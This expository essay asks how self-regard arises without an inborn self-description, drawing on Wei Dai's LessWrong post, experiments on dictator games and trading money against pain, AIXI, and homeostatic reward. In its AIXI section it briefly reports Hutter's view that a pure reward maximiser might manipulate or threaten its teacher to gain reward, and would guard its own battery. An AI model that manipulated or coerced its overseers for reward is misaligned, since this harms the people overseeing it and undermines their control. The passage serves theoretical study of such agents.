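# Why people care more about themselves than about others: how self-regard can arise without an inborn description of oneself

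## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Self-regard is the tendency to give one's own welfare more weight than the equal welfare of other people. It comes in degrees. A person who would pay a hundred dollars to cure their own toothache but only twenty to cure a stranger's identical one has some self-regard, and would have more if they would pay nothing for the stranger. Philosophers have long argued over whether self-regard is reasonable and how much of human motivation it accounts for. How a person comes to favour one particular individual out of billions is a less familiar question.

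Wei Dai raised that question in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dai is a computer engineer who works on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. He thought that building a selfish machine would probably be a bad idea, but that asking how to build one might shed light on selfishness in people.

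Wei Dai stated the puzzle most clearly in the comments, replying to a reader who took "selfish" to mean caring about the welfare of a particular individual. He answered that this left out the essential part, that the individual "happens to be myself". Each human apparently cares about himself more than about others, he wrote, and this needs an explanation because no human brain can contain a description of its owner at birth.

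Billions of people each favour a different person, and in every case that person is themselves. An account of self-regard has to explain this match between the person who favours and the person favoured. If everybody on earth were instead devoted to Napoleon, one description of Napoleon, copied into every head, would explain it.

### Why birth supplies no self-description

Wei Dai asserts the claim about birth without arguing for it, but it is not hard to support. A description of a person has to distinguish that person from everyone else. People usually do this by name, face, date and place of birth, or history. A person's genome is formed at conception, before the person has any of these. Genes help shape the face that later grows, but instructions for growing a face do not put a picture of it in the brain.

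The genome itself cannot serve as the description that leads each person to favour himself. No known process of development copies the genetic sequence into a form the brain could consult. Even if one did, identical twins grow from one fertilised egg and start with the same genome, so the description "whoever carries this DNA" would fit both equally well and give neither a reason to prefer himself to his brother. Yet each twin favours himself. Either the difference comes from outside the genome, or the twins share an instruction that refers to a different person depending on which body carries it.

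Even if a woman's genome did, by some accident, contain a description that fitted only her, any child who inherited it would be born with a special concern for its mother. So would any grandchild who inherited it, perhaps long after her death. Natural selection could not revise the description for each new person, because it works on a much longer timescale than a life. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?* (2010) notes that genes can persist for a thousand generations or more, while individuals come and go. A gene that described one individual would therefore be wrong about every later carrier.

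All this rules out only an inherited description. One commenter on Wei Dai's post objected that people seem to distinguish themselves from others at a very low, instinctive level. That may well be true, but telling one's own hand from somebody else's takes far less than having a description of a person. Another commenter agreed, but added that the instinct might still be enough to *point* to the person in question.

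The phrase "at birth" is also a little imprecise, because a fetus has months of sensation before it is born and may learn something about its own body in that time. It would have learned this from its body rather than inherited it. The safer claim is that nothing a person inherits describes that person in particular.

### Utility, perception and the word "my"

Wei Dai framed his question in terms of decision theory, whose basic concept is the utility function. This is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a diner who prefers soup to salad, and salad to going hungry, the numbers might be 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 0 for going hungry. The diner doesn't have to calculate anything for this description to apply. One of Wei Dai's commenters said that in a sense humans have no values, only things like thoughts and behaviours,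 and that extracting someone's "true values" from these already involves moral judgement. A person's utility function is therefore a model of that person, and probably a rough one.

Rough or not, it allows a compact statement of self-regard. Let u₁, u₂ and so on stand for the welfare of each person, and let w₁, w₂ and so on stand for the weight that an agent gives to each:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

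The agent has self-regard if it gives more weight to its own welfare than to anyone else's. The formula doesn't explain how the largest weight gets assigned to the agent's own welfare. Something has to determine which term refers to the agent, and the puzzle is what does this in a newborn.

The input to the utility function matters. In the set-up of *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), an agent and its environment take turns. The agent performs an action y, and the environment, Q, returns a perception x that depends on the actions so far: xₙ = Q(y₁, …, yₙ). Perception-determined utility depends only on the x's, which are what the agent perceives or receives as reward. World-determined utility depends on how the world is, whether or not the agent perceives it. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* proposes a world-determined utility that is a function of the program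 the world runs on and the agent's actions, on the grounds that together these determine everything that happens.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post gave a more everyday example. He could care about the number of ducks in the pond near where he grew up, even though he cannot see it. That is a world-determined value. If he only wanted to *think* that there were many ducks, a drug that made him think so would satisfy him just as well as real ducks.

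An indexical is an expression or value whose object depends on who uses or holds it, such as "here" or "my pain". Two campers who both value "my being warm" hold the same value, but each cares about their own warmth, so they may quarrel over the last blanket.

Indexical concern for oneself differs from concern for someone who is in fact oneself. Joshua May illustrates the difference in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, using an example from earlier writers. John sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to help him, not realising that he is looking at himself in a mirror. If John's basic desire is simply to help the man with the burning hair, May counts it as a desire about someone else, because John does not represent the man as himself. So even a perfect likeness would not be enough for self-regard unless John also took it as a likeness of himself.

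The remaining term is reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not, by its own standards, choose to replace its values or its way of deciding. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Gandhi in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want to kill anyone and can foresee that taking it would lead him to kill. A smoker who would gladly take a pill to lose the craving for cigarettes is not reflectively consistent about that craving.

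### Three designs for a selfish agent

With these terms, Wei Dai listed the ways to build a selfish agent that the theory of the time suggested to him:

- The agent values its own perceptions. Its utility is perception-determined, like that of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises a reward signal, and other people's comfort counts only so far as it affects what the agent perceives.
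- The agent carries a fixed description of itself. Its utility is world-determined and never changes, and the description, written in when somebody creates the agent, is detailed enough to single that agent out.
- The agent has a narrowing utility function. It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it makes an observation it stops caring about those who have not made the same one.

One reader thought the question was easy. He wrote that people are connected to their own nervous systems and feel only their own pleasures and pains, so they naturally tend to care about those, and that concern for pains one cannot feel is the greater mystery. Wei Dai replied that this was the perception-valuing design, already on his list, and that it led to problems he did not know how to solve. He thought neither the perception-valuing agent nor the narrowing agent was reflectively consistent, because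 each, given the chance, would by its own standards turn itself into a different kind of agent.

An agent with a fixed self-description does not have that trouble, and it is the only agent on the list that would choose to keep its own design. But Wei Dai held that this design is "not applicable to humans", since people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

He did allow that people might acquire such a description later. Perhaps humans begin by valuing their own perceptions, or with a narrowing utility function, and at some point convert themselves into agents with a fixed description. By adulthood, a person has a name, a familiar face and a store of memories from which to build one. But an adult also has detailed descriptions of many other people, including parents, friends and a few celebrities, so something must already have settled which of these people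 would become the object of special concern. A description acquired late could preserve self-regard or make it more precise, but it could hardly be the source of it.

Wei Dai did not claim to have proved that the list was complete, and his readers soon proposed additions. One suggested a stored instruction that refers to whatever body it sits in. Another suggested that infants learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates. A third doubted that people's *values* are selfish at all, and suggested that they may value everyone's experiences alike but tacitly and falsely assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. The resulting behaviour might look the same, but the puzzle would remain, because the false assumption must still make an exception for the right person, and people are not born with a description of that person either.

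### Origin, mechanism and justification

Another commenter asked whether Wei Dai had considered evolution. If agents with varied preferences can affect their own and one another's chances of survival, then after a few generations most of the survivors will be agents that looked after themselves. Wei Dai already assumed that if people are selfish, evolution made them so. He wanted to know how that selfishness might work as a decision procedure, and what the answer implied about what human values are or should be.

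The exchange separates three questions: why natural selection would favour self-regard, how a brain implements it, and whether it is justified. An answer to one can look like an answer to all three. Thirst is a simpler case. It exists because animals that drank when they were short of water left more descendants. It works through sensors that detect the shortage and circuits that turn it into an urge to drink. Neither explanation establishes whether a hiker with one bottle of water should share it.

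Knowing why self-regard evolved tells us less about its mechanism than it seems to. May warns in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article against confusing the cause of a desire with its content. The desire for water may exist only because it helped to propagate genes, but it is a desire for water, not for the propagation of genes. He borrows William James's comparison with a steamship, which burns coal throughout its voyage even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. Selection might likewise favour bodies that look after themselves without giving any of them a desire whose content includes a self.

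Origins may still have some bearing on justification. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe a family of arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge whether those values count as knowledge. Such an argument needs a further premise that the history alone does not supply, for instance that selection would have produced the value whether or not it was correct.

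### Self-regard and psychological egoism

Self-regard is also much weaker than psychological egoism, the thesis that all of a person's ultimate desires aim at that person's own welfare. An ultimate desire is a desire for something as an end in itself. A single ultimate desire for another's good would refute the thesis. May recounts a story in which Abraham Lincoln argued that everyone is ultimately self-interested, then stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When challenged, he reportedly said that he had done it for his own peace of mind. A psychological egoist holds that every action has some explanation of this kind.

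The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others as a case that psychological egoism struggles to explain. His action is consistent with self-regard. Suppose he gives his own life three times the weight of any comrade's, and the grenade would otherwise kill four of them. Their lives together outweigh his, so he jumps. Psychological egoism gives everyone else zero weight, while self-regard requires only that others weigh less than oneself. Evidence that people sometimes care about others for their own sake therefore counts heavily against egoism but not against self-regard.

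Two other doctrines are also called egoism. Ethical egoism is the claim that an action is morally right if and only if it maximises the agent's self-interest, and rational egoism is the corresponding claim about what is rational. Both concern what people ought to do, so they belong with the question of justification. The everyday word "selfish", which Wei Dai used, implies disapproval. May points out that someone who wants a well-deserved nap that will inconvenience nobody is pursuing a personal benefit but is not being selfish.

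The position closest to self-regard is what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism. It holds that people do act unselfishly, but rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this view as empirically plausible. Kavka's claim is largely about how often people put others first, whereas self-regard is about how much weight they give their own welfare relative to that of others. A person who weighs his own welfare one and a half times as heavily as other people's and a person who weighs it fifty times as heavily both have self-regard, and only measurement can show which of them is nearer to the human average.

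## How much people favour themselves in experiments

### Dividing money with a stranger

Economists have mostly measured self-regard with the dictator game. The experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money, say ten dollars. The dictator decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. The two are usually anonymous and never deal with each other again, so the dictator has nothing to gain by being generous. Someone who cared only about his own winnings would keep all ten dollars.

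Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers in *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011). On average, dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent split the sum equally and 5 per cent gave away all of it.

It is tempting to read the 28 per cent as the weight people give to a stranger, but that takes an assumption about money. If every dollar is worth as much as the one before, a dictator who weighs the stranger's welfare at nine tenths of his own should still keep everything, because each dollar counts for more in his own pocket. A partial gift makes sense only if extra dollars are worth less and less. Suppose the value of a sum grows with its logarithm, and let w be the weight of the stranger's welfare when the dictator's own counts as 1. A dictator who gives away a share g then gets

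ln(1 − g) + w ln g

and the best gift is g = w/(1 + w). A gift of 28 per cent implies a w of about 0.39, and an equal split implies a w of 1.

That figure holds only if the logarithm is right, which is a strange assumption for sums this small, because ten dollars hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to anyone with a bank account. Many dictators are probably following some idea of what is decent, and what they give changes with details of the procedure that don't affect the money. Giving drops by about half when the procedure hides each choice even from the experimenter. In one comparison, telling dictators the other player's family name raised the average gift from 18 to 27 per cent.

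How much people give also depends on their other options. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014 and found his results robust with one exception. Engel had reported no significant effect of letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option reduced giving by enough to matter. The weight a person gives to a stranger's interests should not depend on an option he never uses, so the size of his gift can't reflect that weight alone.

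People also differ a great deal in how much they give, and sex explains little of the difference. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020), in *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, collected raw data on 15,016 people from 53 studies and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men, or 0.16 of a standard deviation. The standard deviation was therefore roughly 25 points, about six times the gap between the sexes.

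Differences between societies are harder to interpret. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that dictators give more where people are more involved in markets, but also cites Engel's finding that they give less in more developed countries. Since developed countries generally have more market activity, the two findings suggest opposite effects, and neither supports a simple claim that commerce makes people selfish or civilises them.

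### Friends, relatives and acquaintances

In *Social Discounting* (2006), Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured how much less people care about others who are less close to them. They asked students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, ranked from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to an acquaintance at number 100. The students then chose between a larger sum for themselves alone and a smaller sum for themselves plus $75 for the person at a given rank. By varying the larger sum, Jones and Rachlin found how much each student would give up for that person to get the $75.

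The amounts followed a hyperbola:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here N is the recipient's rank, V is the value of the gift at zero distance, v is the amount the giver will forgo, and k sets how steeply concern falls with distance. In Jones and Rachlin's data k was about 0.05. If V is $75, a student would forgo 75/(1 + 0.05 × 5), or $60, for a close friend at rank 5, and 75/(1 + 0.05 × 100), or $12.50, for an acquaintance at rank 100. Most of the drop occurs among the closest ranks, with the amount falling by about $34 between ranks 1 and 20 but by only $2.50 between ranks 80 and 100.

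Dividing both sides by V gives the weight 1/(1 + kN), which equals 1 when N is 0. The formula therefore treats the self as rank 0, one step closer than the closest friend, and puts self-regard on the same curve as regard for everyone else. But the students never made a choice at rank 0, so extending the curve to the self is an extrapolation. The data cannot show whether people's concern for themselves is a stronger version of their concern for a sister or a different kind of concern.

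Another reason for caution is that large laboratory rewards are almost always hypothetical, as Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) pointed out in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*, and giving away imaginary money costs nothing. The samples are also narrow. *Putting a premium on altruism*, an experiment with South African students, lists eight earlier studies of giving and social distance, six of which used students.

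The slope also depends on when the money arrives. In *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* (Osiński and Karbowski, 2017), 161 college students made hypothetical choices between a reward for themselves and a reward for someone else. Delaying the rewards made the students more generous, and the effect was larger for people they were less close to. Some of the apparent preference for oneself over an acquaintance may therefore be a preference for having something now.

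### Learning what brings a reward

Self-regard may also show in how quickly people learn which of their actions bring rewards. Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, had people learn by trial and error which of two symbols was more likely to bring a reward. Sometimes the reward went to the learner and sometimes to a stranger. People learned to benefit the stranger, but more slowly than they learned to benefit themselves.

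"More slowly" has an exact meaning here. A learner starts with an expectation for each symbol and, after each outcome, moves it part of the way towards what happened:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate. Suppose someone expects 50 points from a symbol and gets 100. With an α of 0.4 the expectation rises to 70, and with an α of 0.2 only to 60. A higher rate isn't always better, because outcomes are partly luck and a fast learner also overreacts to unlucky ones.

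Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, ran the task with 124 healthy adults aged 20 to 80 and two groups of patients with brain damage. One symbol in each pair paid 100 points three times in four, and the other once in four. The points became bonus money for the participant in some blocks and for another person in others, and in the remaining blocks they were worth nothing to anybody. To make the other person real without making them familiar, the researchers had participants exchange a silent wave with a gloved stranger on the far side of a door. (The stranger worked for the researchers, but no participant reported suspecting it.)

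The worthless points give a baseline for how well a person learns when nobody profits. Healthy adults did better than this baseline when earning for themselves. The advantage was smaller in 28 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and they were about as accurate for themselves as for nobody. They also did worse for the stranger, relative to the baseline, than people without the damage. So the brain seems to add something to ordinary learning when the learner stands to gain, and people can lose that addition and still be able to learn.

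People differ in how much worse they perform when they work for someone else. According to a University of Oxford summary of Lockwood's findings, these differences are large, and more empathic people learn faster for others. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making* (title shortened) again found that people updated their expectations more slowly for others. They were also less inclined to use a mental map of the task when deciding for others, and more prosocial people showed smaller differences.

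All these rewards were money or points. People seem to learn how to spare another person painful shocks as well as they learn to spare themselves, and perhaps better.

### Trading money against pain

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues let people trade money for electric shocks and found that most put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own.

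The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes an experiment with 160 adults in 80 anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver. The researchers matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold. The decider sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices between options such as 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always received the money, but the shocks went to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

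Deciders gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the receiver. To add shocks, they wanted 30p each for their own and 50p each for the receiver's. The average decider would accept £4 for ten extra shocks, or 40p a shock, if the shocks were his own, but refuse it if they were a stranger's. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, which reviews the work, reports that the choices were best described by a model with separate numbers for aversion to one's own pain and aversion to the receiver's.

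Crockett and colleagues called this valuation "hyperaltruistic". But the same deciders could also give some of their winnings to charity, and on average they gave only 20 per cent. This suggests that the valuation doesn't measure concern for strangers in general. If it did, most people would have no self-regard at all, and Wei Dai's puzzle would rest on a mistake. In the shock choices, the decider always got the money, so deciders never had to suffer for someone else's benefit.

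In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) asked 63 participants, with an average age of just under 20, to accept or reject offers that combined up to $2 with a shock of up to 8 on the participant's own pain scale of 0 to 10. Each person saw the same hundred offers under four arrangements, and the researchers actually gave the stranger's share of money and shocks to the next participant.

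The table shows what a simple weighing of welfare would predict. Here m is the value of the money to whoever gets it, p is how bad the shock is for whoever feels it, and w is the weight given to the stranger's welfare, as in the dictator game.

| Money goes to | Shock goes to | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Oneself | m > p |
| Oneself | Stranger | m > wp |
| Stranger | Oneself | wm > p |
| Stranger | Stranger | wm > wp |

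Compared with offers in which they get both the money and the shock, people should accept more offers when the stranger takes the shock for their profit, and fewer when they take it for the stranger's, if w is below 1. If w is above 1, both changes should reverse. Volz and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer offers in both cases, which no single value of w can produce. The drop when the stranger took the shock for the participant's profit replicated Crockett's finding, but the drop when the participant took it for the stranger's profit was larger.

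Participants refused most often when the shock was theirs and the money was the stranger's. Using two weights explains the choices better, but doesn't predict this result. If people count a stranger's money at less than their own and a stranger's pain at more, both drops follow. But people should then refuse most often when the stranger gets both the money and the shock, since those offers combine discounted money with magnified pain. Participants' choices depended on who bore the cost for whom, which fixed weights on the two people's money and pain leave out.

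Ordinary morality does fit these findings. Most people think it wrong to hurt somebody for money. Few think it a duty to take pain to make a stranger slightly richer, and Volz and colleagues note that philosophers have long treated such acts as praiseworthy but not required. A person who accepts both ideas will demand more money to let a stranger be shocked than to be shocked himself, but will still decline to take shocks for the stranger's profit, and he can do this without caring more about the stranger than about himself. Crockett and colleagues also found that people took longer over choices that affected the stranger, as one would expect if they were consulting a moral rule, though slowness is weak evidence of what they were thinking.

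The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, interpreted Crockett's result more narrowly, as a reluctance to benefit from another person's suffering. In one arrangement of Volz's experiment, the stranger got both the money and the shock. If people objected only to profiting, they should have accepted these offers more often than offers in which they took the money themselves. The acceptance rates did not differ significantly, which suggests that people mainly disliked imposing the shock. But the difference only just missed significance (P = 0.06) in a sample of 63 participants, so the question is still open.

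Volz and colleagues offer two other explanations. The brain may handle rewards and harms in partly separate circuits, which would make the two hard to weigh against each other. Or people may be cautious because they cannot tell how much a shock hurts someone else. The researchers point out that caution alone would not be enough, since a person with no concern for others could still shock them for money, however uncertain he was about their pain.

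Experiments that weigh one person's pain against another's, with no profit involved, compare the two concerns more directly. In *Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015), people could reallocate painful stimuli between themselves and another person. On average they tried to even out the shares, and they did the same with money. *Social discounting of pain* also ranked the other people by closeness to the participant, with rank 1 the closest. Participants chose whether they or the other person would have the pain. The more severe pain fell to each side equally often, so someone with equal concern for both would choose the other person half the time. Participants gave the pain to the person at rank 1 on only 40 per cent of choices, and some took a severe pain to spare that person a milder one. The figure was 50 per cent at rank 5 and 57 per cent at rank 45.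 People in this experiment put those closest to them above themselves, but not distant acquaintances, let alone strangers.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people do accept serious harm to benefit a stranger. Non-directed kidney donors, for example, undergo major surgery to give up a kidney without choosing who receives it. In *Social discounting and distance perceptions in costly altruism* (2017), Kruti Vekaria and colleagues found that such donors' generosity fell less steeply with social distance than that of matched controls. Under Jones and Rachlin's formula, a person with a k of 0.01 instead of 0.05 would forgo $37.50 for the acquaintance at rank 100, three times as much as the typical student.

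*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* extended the comparison to six kinds of altruist. The social discounting task included 229 altruists and 62 controls. Fifty-nine of the altruists had given a kidney to a stranger. The rest had given a kidney to a chosen recipient, donated bone marrow or liver, worked in humanitarian aid or carried out heroic rescues. The researchers excluded 16 people for inconsistent choices, leaving 275. The study found unselfish traits and distinctive patterns of social decision-making across the six groups, so the difference is not limited to people who volunteer for surgery.

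Questionnaires can miss differences in how much people favour themselves. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, kidney donors and controls did not differ in self-reported empathy or in social value orientation, a standard measure of how people like to divide money with others. The version used in that study had no option for making a sacrifice to benefit someone else, which is what a donor does. The discounting studies don't settle whether donors' generosity towards strangers came before the donation. They tested people who had already donated, and giving a kidney to a stranger might change how a person thinks about strangers.

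### What an explanation has to fit

To fit these results, whatever produces self-regard must allow for degrees of concern between none and full, and for wide differences between people. It can't simply switch concern on for oneself and off for everyone else, because Volz's participants accepted a considerable number of shocks that earned them nothing. Their choices also count against psychological egoism.

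Even one person's tendency to favour himself cannot be a single quantity. In Volz's experiment, how strongly people weighed a stranger's pain against their own profit did not predict how much pain they would accept for the stranger's benefit. A theory that derives self-regard from one quantity, such as how vividly a person feels his own pain, has to explain why one measure did not predict the other when both should depend on that quantity.

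None of these experiments tested how people come to give the extra weight to themselves rather than to someone else, because the researchers always told participants who would get what. In the learning task, the screen showed "you", the stranger's name or "no one". Adults easily applied their self-regard to the word "you", but a newborn cannot read it and has to pick itself out in some other way.

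## An agent that values its own reward, and its counterpart in the body

The simplest explanation of self-regard, offered by a reader of *Where do selfish values come from?*, is that each person is connected to only one nervous system. On this view, nobody needs an inborn description of themselves, because human bodies all grow their nerves on the same plan and each brain is connected to a different body.

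The fact that a pain reaches only one brain can make a person selfish only if pain also determines what that person pursues. People see only through their own eyes, for example, yet they care about many things they can't see. Reward determines what AIXI, Wei Dai's example of a perception-valuing agent, pursues. His objections to this design concern what such an agent would do if it were copied or offered a bet called the counterfactual mugging, so they leave open whether the design explains ordinary self-regard.

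### How AIXI chooses

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a theory of the most intelligent agent possible. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the agent's life as a series of m cycles. In cycle k, the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment then returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. Rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might get +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every other moment.

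AIXI starts out with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, and gives each program q a weight that depends on the program's length in bits, ℓ(q):

weight of q = 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program of 10 bits starts with four times the weight of one of 12 bits. When a program's output fails to match what the agent has received, AIXI discards it. It uses the remaining programs to predict the results of its possible actions, averages the predictions by weight, and picks the action with the highest expected value of

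rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ

which is all the reward from now until the end of its life. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but cut-down approximations have learned noughts and crosses and Pac-Man by trial and error, with no instruction in the rules.

Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, whose weights give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The left lever gives a reward of 5 if the shorter program is right and nothing if the longer one is. The right lever gives 3 in either case. The left lever's expected reward is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so AIXI presses it. Now suppose that the left lever also gives a bystander a painful shock, and that both programs correctly predict his scream. AIXI still presses the left lever, because the scream is part of the observation o and the sum contains only the reward r.

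If AIXI had more cycles left, the bystander might matter, since he might unplug the machine or reward it for stopping. AIXI would then treat him in whatever way brought it the most reward. Hutter thought it might manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more. He left open whether pure reward maximisers would turn out to be egoists and psychopaths, or friendly out of a kind of extended egoism. In either case, AIXI would not value the bystander's welfare for its own sake.

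More intelligence would not remove this indifference. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted as above, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. An agent can be as good as possible at predicting other people's suffering and still give it a weight of zero.

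### Selfish without a self

This construction contains no description of AIXI itself. Hutter imagines putting AIXI in a humanoid robot, with a reward based partly on the state of the robot's battery and limbs. The robot would be "born" knowing essentially nothing about the world, and without a teacher it would soon run out of power. It has no inborn description of itself, the same condition that makes self-regard in humans puzzling.

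AIXI cannot represent itself accurately. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and its own calculation is harder than that, so no environment it considers can contain an exact copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly points out that an environment containing a second AIXI would not be among those the first one considers.

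One of Wei Dai's commenters said more bluntly that AIXI could not find itself in the universe at all. Another replied that AIXI is only the definition of a strategy, so it makes no sense to ask what it understands. AIXI chooses the same lever on either view.

This ignorance does have practical drawbacks. An AIXI robot could learn that its reward drops when a certain battery runs low, and it would then guard the battery like anything else its reward depended on. But it would get no such warning about a blow that destroyed its computer at once. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* raises a related worry, suggesting that a reward-driven agent cannot protect or improve its own hardware if it does not model itself.

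Giving the agent a model of itself would not make it less selfish. Wyeth and Hutter review several attempts to build in such a model. Reflective AIXI considers a range of environments wide enough to include agents like itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy and learns about it as it learns about the world. Both still maximise reward. Another variant, joint AIXI, treats its own actions and what it perceives as a single sequence to predict. Wyeth and Hutter proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, the agent's beliefs can fail even in a very simple environment that repeats each action back. So it is difficult to build a self-model into such an agent, and selfishness does not require one.

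AIXI selfishly favours the body that contains it only if its reward comes from that body. One reader asked Wei Dai about an agent that travels in the backpack of the person it cares about. If AIXI is in the backpack and its reward depends on the wearer's comfort instead of a robot's battery, it will look after the wearer, without any change to its prior or to the quantity it maximises.

Animals have this connection from the start. The nerves that carry pain and hunger signals run from an animal's body to its own brain, and they can grow without any information about whose body it is.

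### What a genome can reach

A genome can provide this wiring, and perhaps also a mechanism that finds a person's description of themselves in the brain and attaches special value to it. Wei Dai allowed that people acquire detailed descriptions of themselves as they grow up, so with such a mechanism it would hardly matter that newborns lack one.

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), argued in 2022 that a genome probably cannot do this. Suppose a designer wants an AI system to value trees. Before training, nobody can tell which parts of the system will come to represent trees, so nobody can write a rule in advance that uses those parts to count trees. The same problem applies to a genome and a brain, because the genome's instructions are complete before the brain has learned anything. Turner thought that learned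 concepts form in the cortex, that the cortex probably starts out with random connections, and that even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. He concluded that no inherited circuit can detect when somebody is thinking about something like death or their family.

Sensory nerves are different, because they have what Turner calls fixed neural addresses. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in everyone, so a genome could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces and let the detector trigger reward. Pain fibres and taste buds have fixed addresses too. Turner's examples of things that have to be learned don't include a person's idea of himself as one person among others, but that idea has to be learned too.

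His main evidence came from people blind from birth, whose brains assign functions to regions very differently. If people cared about others because an inherited circuit checked a particular spot in the brain for thoughts about people, that circuit would check the wrong spot in people born blind, and they should care less about others. One commenter doubted that this was decisive because so little is known about how a brain's structure relates to what it computes.

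One commenter raised a stronger objection, based on the body's older control systems. Animals regulated their temperature and hunger, and reacted to danger, long before they had a cortex. The commenter argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from these systems, so its concepts are connected to them. For example, just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response. The genome could then influence learned concepts without specifying where they are in the brain. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but he asked for evidence that the influence extends to abstract ideas.

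Another commenter pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick has an inborn circuit that responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby. This circuit guides the chick while it learns what its parent looks like. The chick usually follows the right bird, though it can also attach itself to a human or a glider. Turner answered that the chick senses all of this directly, and he had never denied that genomes could make use of the senses.

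A more ambitious suggestion was that a genome might hold a few rough examples of a concept and later pick out the neuron that responded to them most strongly. Turner accepted that this was possible in principle but thought it unlikely to work. After one discussion he guessed that there was about an 8 per cent chance that genomes reach several such concepts, and he later lowered his guess to 3 per cent. One critic thought the dispute was ill-defined, because every trait depends on both genes and surroundings, and proposed asking instead how much a trait changes when either the genes or the surroundings change.

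These objections weaken Turner's general claim, but the first two support the anatomical explanation of self-regard. In both, inherited influences affect a concept through the body or the senses. The concept of oneself should be unusually easy to affect this way. A child learns about many people, but only the child is present every time the child feels pain. If learned concepts gain importance by predicting signals from the body, the child's concept of itself should gain more importance than its concept of anyone else.

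### Reward as the repair of a body

AIXI receives its reward from outside, while an animal's body has to generate its own. Most theories of reinforcement learning do not explain where this reward comes from, as *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed an answer. They describe the state of a body by a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as its glucose level and its temperature. Each has a set point, h₁*, h₂* and so on, at which the body works best. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points:

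D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. Reward is the fall in drive:

reward = D before − D after

For a single quantity, with n and m both equal to 1, the drive is the distance from the set point. If the set point is 100 and the eater's level is 80, the drive is 20. A meal that raises the level to 95 reduces the drive to 5, so the reward is 15. A second meal of the same size would raise the level past the set point to 110 and increase the drive to 10, so the reward would be −5.

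Now suppose the hungry person gives the first meal to a stranger whose level is also 80. The stranger's drive falls by 15. The giver's stays at 20, so the giver's reward is 20 − 20 = 0. It would be 0 however hungry the stranger was, because the giver's drive does not depend on the stranger's blood sugar.

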